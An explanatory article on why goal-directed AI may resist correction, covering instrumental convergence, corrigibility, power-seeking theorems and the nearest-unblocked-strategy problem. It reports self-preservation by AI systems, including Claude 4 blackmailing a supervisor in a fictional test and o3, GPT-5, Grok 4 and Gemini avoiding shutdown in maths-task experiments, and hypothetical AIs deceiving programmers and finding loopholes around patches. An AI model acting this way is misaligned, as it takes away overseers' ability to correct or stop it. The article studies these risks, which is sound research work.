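# Averting an AI's Instrumental Reasons to Resist Correction

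## Why almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist correction

An AI that pursues a goal will usually do worse at it if its operators switch it off or give it a different one. It therefore has a reason to stop them, whether the goal is to cure a disease, win at chess or make paperclips. AI safety researchers have discussed this argument since the late 2000s, mostly in relation to systems more capable than their overseers, since those systems might be able to act on such a reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote many pages on AI alignment for the online encyclopedia Arbital. There he asked whether engineers could build an AI in which the reasons to resist never arise, an approach called averting. The alternative is patching, or forbidding or penalising a particular bad behaviour while the reason for it remains.

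### Utility functions, consequentialism and corrigibility

The argument concerns consequentialist agents, which choose actions based on the outcomes they expect. Yudkowsky notes in Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* that a chess program that searches many moves ahead is a consequentialist within the game. Outside chess, actions have uncertain results, and an agent that can only rank outcomes cannot decide whether a small chance of an excellent outcome is better than a near-certain fair one. To decide, it needs a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For each action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds up the results. It takes the action with the highest total, which is called the action's expected utility.

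Some systems behave much like this without forecasting anything. A program that learned Pong by trial and error may only repeat moves that won before. Yudkowsky calls such systems pseudoconsequentialist and thinks the argument can apply to them too.

Arbital's *Corrigibility* defines a corrigible AI by four conditions. First, the AI has no preference or pressure to interfere when its operators try to modify, impede or halt it. Second, it does not manipulate or deceive them, especially about anything that might lead them to modify it. Third, it does not try to hide its thought processes. Fourth, it either has no wish to rewrite itself, build other agents or hand some of its thinking to outside systems, or it keeps the larger system corrigible when it does.

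The first part is the demanding one because it covers the agent's reasons as well as its conduct. An AI that is locked out of the controls but would otherwise resist shutdown does not count as corrigible. Yudkowsky also describes a stronger version, in which the AI would rebuild a broken shutdown button, but he leaves it out of the main definition because designers might prefer an AI that is passive about its own shutdown to one that helps with it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, ask for a little more in *Corrigibility* (2015), the paper that formally introduced the notion. They want a corrigible system to repair broken safety measures, or at least to tell the programmers.

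### The incentive in numbers

Even an errand like bringing someone coffee gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, according to Arbital's *Shutdown problem*. Suppose the errand is worth 100 to the AI if it keeps running and 10 if the operators shut it down partway, and suppose it puts the chance of shutdown at 20%. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82.

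If the AI disables the button, it gets 100 for certain, which is 18 more than it expects if it leaves the button alone. It would therefore accept a loss of up to 18 units to disable the button, whether from delay, spilled coffee or anything else its utility function counts as a loss. The 18 is the chance of shutdown times the loss from shutdown, 0.2 × 90. Even halving the chance would gain the AI 9 units. Reducing the chance of shutdown or the loss from it shrinks the incentive, but the incentive disappears only when one of the two reaches zero.

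Soares and colleagues prove a version of this in a three-step model: the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If the utility of shutting down is below a certain threshold, the agent prefers a first action that makes the press less likely, even though it is worse for the task.

The 18 units that the coffee-fetching AI gains by disabling its shutdown button come entirely from the errand, since its utility function doesn't include survival. In Arbital's *Instrumental pressure*, Yudkowsky uses the term "instrumental pressure" for a reason like this, which comes only from an action's usefulness for the agent's goal, and he distinguishes it from a decision. If the designers subtract 50 units whenever the AI disables the button, disabling it yields 50 units and leaving it alone yields 82, so the AI leaves it alone. The penalty changes the AI's decision,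 but the pressure remains, because the AI could still gain the 18 units through any plan that prevents shutdown without counting as "disabling the button", such as talking the operator out of pressing it.

The same arithmetic limits the incentive, since this AI will not give up 19 units to save 18. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection. It distinguishes the claim that many agents will pursue things like power to some degree from the claim that they will pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Writers on the subject often conflate the two. Most people want some money, but very few rob banks. The objection is right that a reason to resist is not necessarily a reason to resist by any means. But how far an AI would go depends on how much resisting would lower its own utility, and if its utility function counts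 only coffee, harm to bystanders does not itself lower it.

### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential statement of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference in 2008. His example in the accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot whose only goal was to play chess. Engineers could build it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, so long as it took the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

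Omohundro began with self-improvement. A system that makes its own algorithms more efficient performs better for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to make such changes. But a change that subtly altered its goals would do lasting damage by the standard of its current goals, so it also has reason to study itself carefully and make those goals explicit before changing anything. He then argued that such a system would come to represent its goals as a utility function. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere better. A system that can inspect its own design has an incentive to remove flaws of this kind, and Omohundro argued that this process ends in an agent that maximises expected utility.

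A system that maximises its present utility function has a reason to keep it, because a future self with a different function would work for something else. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot would resist being changed to play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. It would also resist being unplugged, because it would then play no chess at all. And it would seek space, time, matter and energy, which help with almost any goal, with no built-in concern for whoever had them before. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro complained that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the point about unplugging while very smart people kept arguing against it.

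Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so he did not claim that every possible AI would behave this way. He listed three situations in which a system would want to change its own utility function. The function might refer to its own stored copy, for instance by rewarding the system for having the value zero written there. It might take up so much storage that the system would benefit from deleting a part unlikely ever to matter. Or the system might add a desire for revenge and show it to a rival to make its threat to retaliate believable, a case Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman. These exceptions give an operator little reason to expect that an AI would let them fix a mistake in its goals.

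An AI's reasons to resist correction can be "counteracted" either by giving it opposing reasons or by removing the original ones, which is what averting means. Omohundro took the first approach in 2013 when he proposed adding prosocial terms to the utility function and surrounding AI systems with laws and enforcement, much as societies deal with human sociopaths.

### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

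The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The thesis is that certain intermediate aims raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He preferred this language to Omohundro's "drives", which suggests an inner urge. He observed that filing a tax return is useful for many human purposes, though nobody has a drive to do it.

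Bostrom described five categories of instrumental goals. The first is self-preservation, since an agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists. The second, goal-content integrity, means keeping one's final goals unaltered, and Bostrom considered it more fundamental than survival for software. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy or machine, provided something continues to pursue the same goal. The third, cognitive enhancement, helps an agent make better decisions. The fourth, technological perfection, gives it more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever it values. The fifth, resource acquisition, supplies those inputs.

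Even an agent with a modest goal may have a reason to acquire more resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to check the count, and then to check the checks. Each test makes it slightly more certain, so if using resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. However, Bostrom noted that an agent with a reliable expert adviser may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and that one that arrives after its rivals have claimed everything may find no resources worth pursuing.

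He allowed four exceptions to goal preservation:

- **Social signalling.** An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify the change, in order to get deals it would otherwise miss.
- **Social preferences.** Others may care what the agent's goals are, and the agent may want to satisfy or frustrate them.
- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent might want to become the kind of agent that values compassion.
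- **Storage costs.** Bostrom shared this one with Omohundro.

The second comes closest to what an engineer would want, which is an AI that changes its goals because its operators want it to. But it works only if the AI already cares enough about what they want.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute the goal-preservation argument. They argue that a goal no longer binds an agent that has dropped it, so the agent never irrationally fails to pursue a goal it still has. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic adapted one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic argues that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then. *How it could not be instrumental to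 preserve any goal*, a reply defending the paper, grants that preserving a goal is usually useful for achieving it and denies only that abandoning it is irrational.

An agent that judges future outcomes by its current utility function will protect that function. An agent that judges them by whatever function it will have at the time has no such reason, though another commenter pointed out that it would be drawn to rewrite itself with goals that are very easy to achieve. Omohundro's argument still holds for the first kind of agent, which is the kind it describes, but it doesn't follow from instrumental rationality alone.

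### Why no survival instinct is needed

The thesis is that advanced AIs would try to survive because surviving helps them achieve their goals. People new to it often take it to mean that these AIs will have something like an urge to live. Yudkowsky rejects that reading in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* with a deliberately bad argument that plane passengers must have a special love of buying tickets, since nobody boards without one. In fact, they buy tickets to get where they want to go.

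The kind of AI considered here always picks the available plan π that maximises E[U | π], the utility it expects given that plan. A class of plans is called convergent if, for most utility functions U, the plan the AI picks is in that class. U need not mention the class. For example, a paperclip maximiser would not tear down a working paperclip factory for scrap, because that would mean fewer paperclips, even though it looks as if it values resources. It would also accept shutdown if shutdown somehow led to more paperclips.

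This resistance to shutdown comes from the same process that makes the AI good at its task, so engineers can't remove it by finding and deleting a separate survival module.

Yudkowsky presents the claim as a default, to which particular goals can be exceptions. He also says that supporting it requires showing that a strategy beats the alternatives, not just doing nothing. For example, a $20,000 plane ticket will get someone to San Francisco, but a $400 one is the better buy. As a rough standard, he imagines all the short computer programs that could serve as utility functions and asks whether at least 90% of them would favour the strategy. He judges this informally; formal proofs of convergence came later.

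*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies a weak point in the step from goals to agents. Agents usually have several goals, and self-preservation can serve one of them without serving the whole set. An errand-runner might also care about doing what its operators ask. If obeying a shutdown order were worth 90 to it, it would lose nothing overall by being shut down, and the 18 units would vanish. The thesis therefore needs an assumption about what an agent's goals contain and how much weight each carries. This also suggests where designers could focus, since a successful design would have to get those contents and weights right.

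### The open problem

Yudkowsky states the general task in Arbital's *Averting instrumental pressures*: to find a way of building an AI so that a harmful convergent pressure does not materialise, and to do it without inviting the nearest unblocked strategy, the option most like a forbidden one that the prohibition fails to cover. He singles out six pressures on an advanced AI as especially important to avert:

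1. to improve itself and increase its capabilities as fast as possible;
2. to make the programmers believe it is aligned, whether or not it is, and to deceive or manipulate them in other ways so that they do not change it or hold it back;
3. to avoid safe shutdown or suspension, and to create outside copies that continue after it has gone through the motions of shutting down;
4. to keep the programmers from aborting or defeating its plans;
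5. to search for ways around safety precautions that limit its capabilities or complicate its goal;
6. to model humans in the greatest possible detail.

Self-improvement heads the list. In *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*, Yudkowsky (2016) writes that large, rapid gains in capability are one of the main reasons he expects alignment to be hard. Lawfare's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* disputes the assumption that capable systems would naturally try to improve themselves, arguing that their incentives are more complicated than the classic accounts allow. Omohundro had already noticed one complication, the risk that a botched modification would corrupt the system's goals.

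A more basic disagreement is about whether to try to avert such pressures at all. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats instrumental goals as structural features of AI systems that people should manage rather than eliminate. Yudkowsky would object that if people only manage these goals, operators will have to keep managing an AI that has reasons to get around them.

He hopes to avoid fighting the six pressures one by one. He suggests starting with utility indifference, an approach that tries to make an AI value being switched to another goal, such as shutting down, exactly as much as carrying on. Shutdown is a good test case because it is the crudest form of correction and, as Soares and colleagues put it, shows the problems of corrigibility "in miniature". In the coffee example, the AI interferes because the operators' choice lowers its expected utility from 100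 to 10. A programmer's decision to edit its goals or abort its plan also lowers its expected utility, so the AI gains by influencing that decision too. A method that removed this gain for the button might therefore remove it in the other cases.

Yudkowsky presents this as a hope on the Arbital page, writing that researchers might "somehow generalize" the solution. The analogy is closest for shutdown, aborted plans and deception meant to prevent changes. It is weaker for self-improvement and modelling humans, which would help an AI with its task even if no operator ever tried to intervene. For these pressures, Yudkowsky sketches a separate toy problem based on a simple game in which an agent hunts for gold on a grid. The agent should want the gold and information in general, but have no incentive to find out what is in the upper right-hand corner.

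## What the power-seeking theorems prove, and what trained models do

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that most goals give an agent a reason to keep running. Proving something like this requires defining a goal, the kind of agent that pursues it, and what "most" means. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) supplied these definitions and proved such a result for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. Their theorems describe mathematically ideal agents. Researchers have begun to test separately what real language models do when they face shutdown.

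### An environment without a reward

Turner and colleagues start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement learning environment. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule giving the probability that an action takes the agent from one state to another. Together these determine what the agent can do. Normally the model also has a reward function, which gives each state a number that the agent receives whenever it is there. Turner and colleagues keep the rest of the model fixed and study how the best behaviour changes as the reward function varies.

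A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible in the environment. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards: a reward t steps away is worth γ^t times as much as the same reward now. When γ is near 0, only the next step matters, and when γ equals 1, only the long-run average reward matters.

In their main example, the agent starts at a junction with three exits. One leads to a terminal state, which the agent can never leave and which can stand for shutdown. Another leads left, to a room with two states, only one of which lets the agent stay put. The last leads right, to a room where it can stay in either of two states. Turner and colleagues measure how well placed the agent is in each state s with a quantity they call POWER:

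POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward of the starting state, V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from there, and E is the average over many reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the terminal state the agent collects the same reward r forever, for a total of r / (1 − γ). Subtracting the initial r leaves rγ / (1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ) / γ, gives r. The terminal state's POWER is therefore the average value of r, which is 1/2. In the right-hand room the agent can stay in whichever of the two states has the higher reward, so POWER is the average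 of the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3. In the left-hand room the agent can visit one of the states only every other step. Its POWER from the other state is between 1/2 and 2/3, and falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

POWER in this sense is the ability to do well at a range of possible goals, not control over people. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER would disempower others.

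### What "most" means

These POWER values depend on which reward functions are averaged. If the only one rewards shutdown and nothing else, the terminal state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a claim that did not depend on a particular distribution of reward functions.

The power-seeking theorems compare two options, such as going left and going right, across shuffled versions of a reward function. Each shuffle keeps the same list of numbers but reassigns them to different states, and the full set of shuffled versions is the function's orbit. Going right is better for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions strictly favour right as strictly favour left. The theorems apply the same definition to probability distributions over reward functions, shuffled in the same way.

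This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because an even split satisfies it. But when one option offers strictly more than the other, Turner and colleagues also prove that the reverse claim fails, so at least one orbit has an uneven split.

The proof works by swapping rewards between the two rooms. Anything the agent can do in the left-hand room has a counterpart in the right-hand room, which also offers something extra. So if a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes going right strictly better. No two reward functions become the same one under this swap, so those that favour left cannot outnumber those that favour right.

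Suppose, for example, that an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, A, B, C or shutdown, and only its long-run average reward matters. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better somewhere else. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of A, B or C turns each of the six assignments into three of the 18. With 100 states, shutdown would be best in only 1% of assignments.

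The paper's Corollary 6.14 generalises this. It concerns agents that maximise average reward and can reach at least two states where they could stay forever. For any one of those states, under most reward functions, ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up there. With three or more such states, the reverse claim fails.

The corollary applies to A as well as to shutdown, since A is also best in only six of the 24 assignments. But an agent can usually pass through a state like A on its way to somewhere better, as a robot might pause in the middle of a room, whereas it can't leave shutdown. An agent that tends not to end up in a terminal state must therefore tend to avoid entering it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but removing its scoring. A player who runs into a ghost ends in a single "game over" state, while one who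 stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". The condition matters because the corollary is about where the agent ends up, so the agent has a reason under it to interfere only if interfering would keep it out of the terminal state.

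### From ideal agents to imperfect ones

The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments where the agent always knows which state it is in. In real tasks, agents usually can't observe the full state, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold in these settings too, but caution that the results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

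Turner and colleagues use a lottery to show how POWER can mislead when the agent is not ideal. Some policy picks the winning ticket, so the POWER formula treats anyone who can buy a ticket as able to win, even though someone who doesn't know the winning number has no such ability in practice. They suggest a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows how to find, which may make a different state look more powerful.

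The action that leads to more POWER can also be less likely to be optimal. In another of their examples, one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3, yet for randomly drawn rewards the first action is optimal only a third of the time. It is therefore not true by definition that an optimal agent seeks POWER.

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) relaxed the assumption that agents act optimally and showed that power-seeking tendencies arise for a wide range of "parametrically retargetable" decision procedures. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if changing a setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another.

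A careless agent might pick the best of the four end states 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Averaged over the 24 assignments, it still ends in shutdown only a quarter of the time, as often as a perfect agent, because its mistakes lead it away from shutdown as often as towards it. The result doesn't apply to a machine that ignores its rewards and always shuts down, but no one could use such a machine for anything else. Turner notes that useful AI training processes are often retargetable, which makes this extension beyond perfect agents a serious one. He also showed that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

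### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

Each of the 24 assignments counts equally, no matter how likely training is to produce it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes this his main complaint in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but we learn little from this about how likely he was to become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more swaps that favour crime without making him any more dangerous. Thorstad argues that the same is true of an AI with a reasonable capacity for moral learning.

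He also shows how much the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. In the four-state case, splitting shutdown into five versions gives eight end states, and a version of shutdown is best in 5/8 of the possible assignments instead of 1/4. A capable agent would probably see the five versions as equivalent, in which case shuffling their rewards independently is a poor guide to its goals, and the original count needs further justification too.

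Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking to disempower humanity. This objection matters more for arguments about catastrophe than for correction, since an AI that resists shutdown is a problem for its operators even if it doesn't seek to disempower humanity.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar included training in their mathematical model. As Thorstad explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they suppose that an agent has learned a reward function that gives the right behaviour in every state it visited during training. They then place the agent in a new state where it can shut down or move to other unfamiliar states. Training has not determined the rewards for shutdown or for these other states, so they treat every reward function consistent with training as equally likely. If one of these functions makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward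 with that of a state to which the agent can keep returning gives a function under which shutdown is no longer best, provided the agent discounts the future little enough. Each additional state of this kind allows another swap, so adding enough of them makes the chance that the agent favours shutdown arbitrarily small.

Thorstad replies that training does shape behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Someone who has learned not to steal won't steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one, and language models similarly learn general concepts such as theft. This is a convincing objection to treating all the remaining reward functions as equally likely, but it doesn't establish which lesson a model will generalise. A model that has spent its training finishing tasks might learn that stopping is acceptable when someone asks, or that finishing comes first.

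Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited form of convergence without relying on a reinforcement learning model. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has a random utility function, meaning one that favours no outcome in advance. If one choice leaves the agent with every prospect that another does and more, the agent is more likely to take it. This favours survival, because a destroyed agent has only one prospect left, which a surviving agent could usually also get by doing nothing. Such an agent might also give something up or take a risk to survive.

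Tarsney proves that when choices involve giving something up, as most real choices do, no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the others at 1 expects 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and only 5/6 from the other option. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 expects 1/3 from ruling something out and 1/2 from raising the chance of its favourite. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent it is can't say which option offers more useful power.

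Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. It is less informative about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Similarly, an AI that can avoid shutdown without giving anything up has an easy choice, but one that has to fight its operators to stay on faces a trade-off, and its choice depends on what it values.

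More recently, Turner has argued against the idea that the space of possible plans is dangerous regardless of which AI chooses among them. He imagines standing in a hallway with a one-way door to apples at one end and a one-way door to bananas at the other. The building prevents anyone from having both, but it doesn't determine which door a person takes. Similarly, the world determines how much less often safe plans succeed than dangerous ones. Whether an AI accepts that lower chance of success depends on its goals and on how it generates and selects plans.

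On Turner's account, the pressure to resist shutdown does not come from the world alone, so designers might avert it by changing either the AI's goals or the way it turns goals into plans. In the four-state case, though, choosing one of the six assignments that favour shutdown would not help, because the agent would shut down at once. Designers need an agent that they can direct towards A, B or C but that does not steer away from shutdown when they call for it. The theorems don't rule out such an agent, but they show why an arbitrary reward function is unlikely to produce one.

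### Shutdown experiments on language models

Language models have no known utility function, so researchers have to infer what drives them from their behavior. In one widely reported test, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a simpler experiment, with no scandal to exploit, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, the models learned that the next request would trigger a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's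 o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

Resistance depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. When the user's instructions told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instructions added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and to 2% only when they put shutdown above every other instruction.

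Thorstad doesn't find the original result surprising, because the researchers had given the models a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. He also points out that this is one study of one task, that the task involved no serious harm, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. That last point is true only when the instructions mentioned compliance. When they didn't, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

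In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar test to find out why models behave this way. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to collect a series of maths questions and submit all the answers at the end. On the third request, the model learned that asking for the next question would shut it down before it could submit anything. The researchers counted it as compliant only if it asked for the next question immediately, and ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

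| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| It may receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions, and it should keep requesting questions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after shutdown wipes it | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after it submits its answers | 100% |

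Gemini did not sabotage all of the 93% of runs in which it failed to comply. In some, it tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which the researchers counted as failures but Palisade would not have. When Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, it always mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress in its written reasoning. The clarified instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, since even the threat of permanent replacement made no difference.

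They do not claim that their wording would work everywhere. 1,000 successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and a changed environment might bring the resistance back. They also didn't test Grok 4, the model that Palisade found hardest to persuade. When they tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their own environment, those instructions worked less well than the ones they had written. That sensitivity to wording is itself a problem for an operator, since nobody can write instructions for every situation an AI might meet.

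Some models also suspected a test. Gemini wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply under the original instructions, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures after the advance warning. A model that gets around a shutdown because it thinks that doing so is the puzzle may behave differently when the shutdown is real. Conversely, a model might comply because it suspects that researchers are checking whether it will.

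The Google DeepMind team could see these suspicions because Gemini wrote out its reasoning. Future researchers may not be able to rely on written reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening. Such monitoring typically uses another AI to review a model's actions and written reasoning. If the reasoning becomes less informative, experimenters will find it harder to tell whether a model is complying or only appearing to comply for the test.

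A commenter on the Google DeepMind post rejected ambiguity as the explanation. The commenter argued that the models recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them finish the task, but gave more weight to an explicit instruction once they had one. One of the post's defenders replied that the results can be explained by "narrow" instrumental convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task. The defender said the results are not evidence that training has instilled a general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter answered that this narrow reasoning is exactly the concern, because a more capable AI could apply it to many more tasks.

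The experiment fits the commenter's account of the pressure to resist shutdown, whether or not it is evidence of a survival drive. Gemini complied without any clarification once it had submitted its answers and shutdown could no longer stop it from finishing the task. While the task was unfinished, the clearer instruction may have changed Gemini's decision without removing its reason to resist, as the 50-unit penalty did with the coffee-fetching AI.

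## The case against patching, and the non-adversarial principle

Yudkowsky's main objection to patching is that an AI which still has a reason to resist correction will look for other ways to do so. It will probably find one its designers did not think to forbid.

### The AI that makes people happy

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose utility function measures human happiness as a property of brain states. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. The pleased programmers give it more computing power, and it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and change the utility function to subtract 100 units from any outcome in which the AI administers heroin to humans.

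The AI switches to cocaine. The programmers penalise every prohibited drug, so it considers inventing a new one. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it. When they penalise using machines, it plans to pay humans instead. They extend the penalty to all involuntary drugging, with an exception for the better parts of psychiatric hospitals, and the AI plans an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After one more penalty, it goes back to the rubbish. Later it becomes capable enough to stop the programmers from editing it, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce enormous quantities of their own opiates.

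To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI values the heroin plan at 90, the cocaine plan at 88 and household chores at 20. The penalty lowers the heroin plan to −10, so the AI's best plan is now cocaine, which it values only 2 units less than it originally valued heroin. A penalty of 1,000 would work no better, because its size has no effect on plans it doesn't cover.

In general, the AI starts round i with a utility function U_i, and its best available plan X_i is one the programmers dislike. They add a penalty P_i, which is negative for the plans they want to exclude and zero for the rest:

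U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i

The AI's best plan is now acceptable, and it stays acceptable until the AI can think of more plans. Its best plan is then X_{i+1}, which resembles X_i but falls just outside the penalty. Because of this delay, each patch may pass every test the programmers run at the time. Yudkowsky therefore doubts that fixing the visible faults of today's systems will produce systems that stay safe as they become more capable.

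He expects the problem to recur under three conditions. First, the AI is a consequentialist, or at least runs a search in which the criteria that led to the blocked plan also lead to similar ones. Second, it works in a domain too rich for anyone to list those similar plans. A programmer can forbid the centre square in noughts and crosses and check that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can check every chemical or trick that might substitute for heroin. Third, the designers can't specify exactly what they value in that domain. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every winning move, but nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of a win, because checkmate is exactly defined.

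Similarly, when a government bans a profitable practice, businesses move to whatever barely satisfies the letter of the law. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, an early AI program, did the same when it designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules kept fuel tenders in reserve, and Eurisko found that warships could serve as tenders, then trade places with damaged ships at the front. The tournament directors changed the rules for 1982. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they closed, including one that let a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

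### Can designers write better safeguards?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks competent engineers would avoid the problem. He said so in an online debate that Ben Pace reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Computer scientist Stuart Russell had described a coffee-fetching agent, the one human who might switch the agent off, and a button that lets the agent switch off the human. The agent's optimal policy is to press the button, however small the risk of being switched off.

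LeCun replied that nobody sensible would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. Designers would also include a way to add terms if the machine misbehaved in ways they had not foreseen. He argued that humans work like this, since evolution built some terms into their objectives, and education and laws shape the rest. He added that the robot has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.

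The last point is correct, but it doesn't help an operator who wants to stop the robot halfway. The safeguard terms are patches unless they capture everything the designers care about. Adding terms later works only if the AI allows it, and whether it will is the question in dispute. In the happiness story, the programmers have the mechanism LeCun describes, and it works until the AI can block it.

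The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong accepted that the problem was real and suggested that an AI could learn from its patches. Suppose a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase and its programmers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, so they forbid that too, and so on for other colours. From these prohibitions, the robot could infer that it shouldn't break any vases. Armstrong pointed out that even the first patch needs some learning of this kind, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any place and any lighting. He hoped that enough varied examples might lead an AI to infer quite different restrictions, such as one on imprisoning small children, but he worried that it might learn to manipulate the people giving the examples.

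Learning works best here if the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the examples. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But if a person rewards the AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than whatever the person had in mind. Yudkowsky is pessimistic partly because the set of molecules that count as "poisonous" has a very complicated shape, and he thinks "low-value" is much more complicated. A set of labelled examples is unlikely to pin down every way a plan could be bad.

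Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a different objection in a comment on the Arbital page. He agreed that maximising one thing while penalising some bad ways of getting it "looks totally doomed", so he didn't expect anyone to build such a system. He thought the argument counted against AIs that pursue an explicitly defined goal, and that anyone who wants to promote something they can't define has to build a system that doesn't maximise a defined quantity. He expected reasonable researchers to explore designs that work, or that fail for subtle reasons, and suspected that many who dismiss the problem don't expect advanced AIs to have explicit goals.

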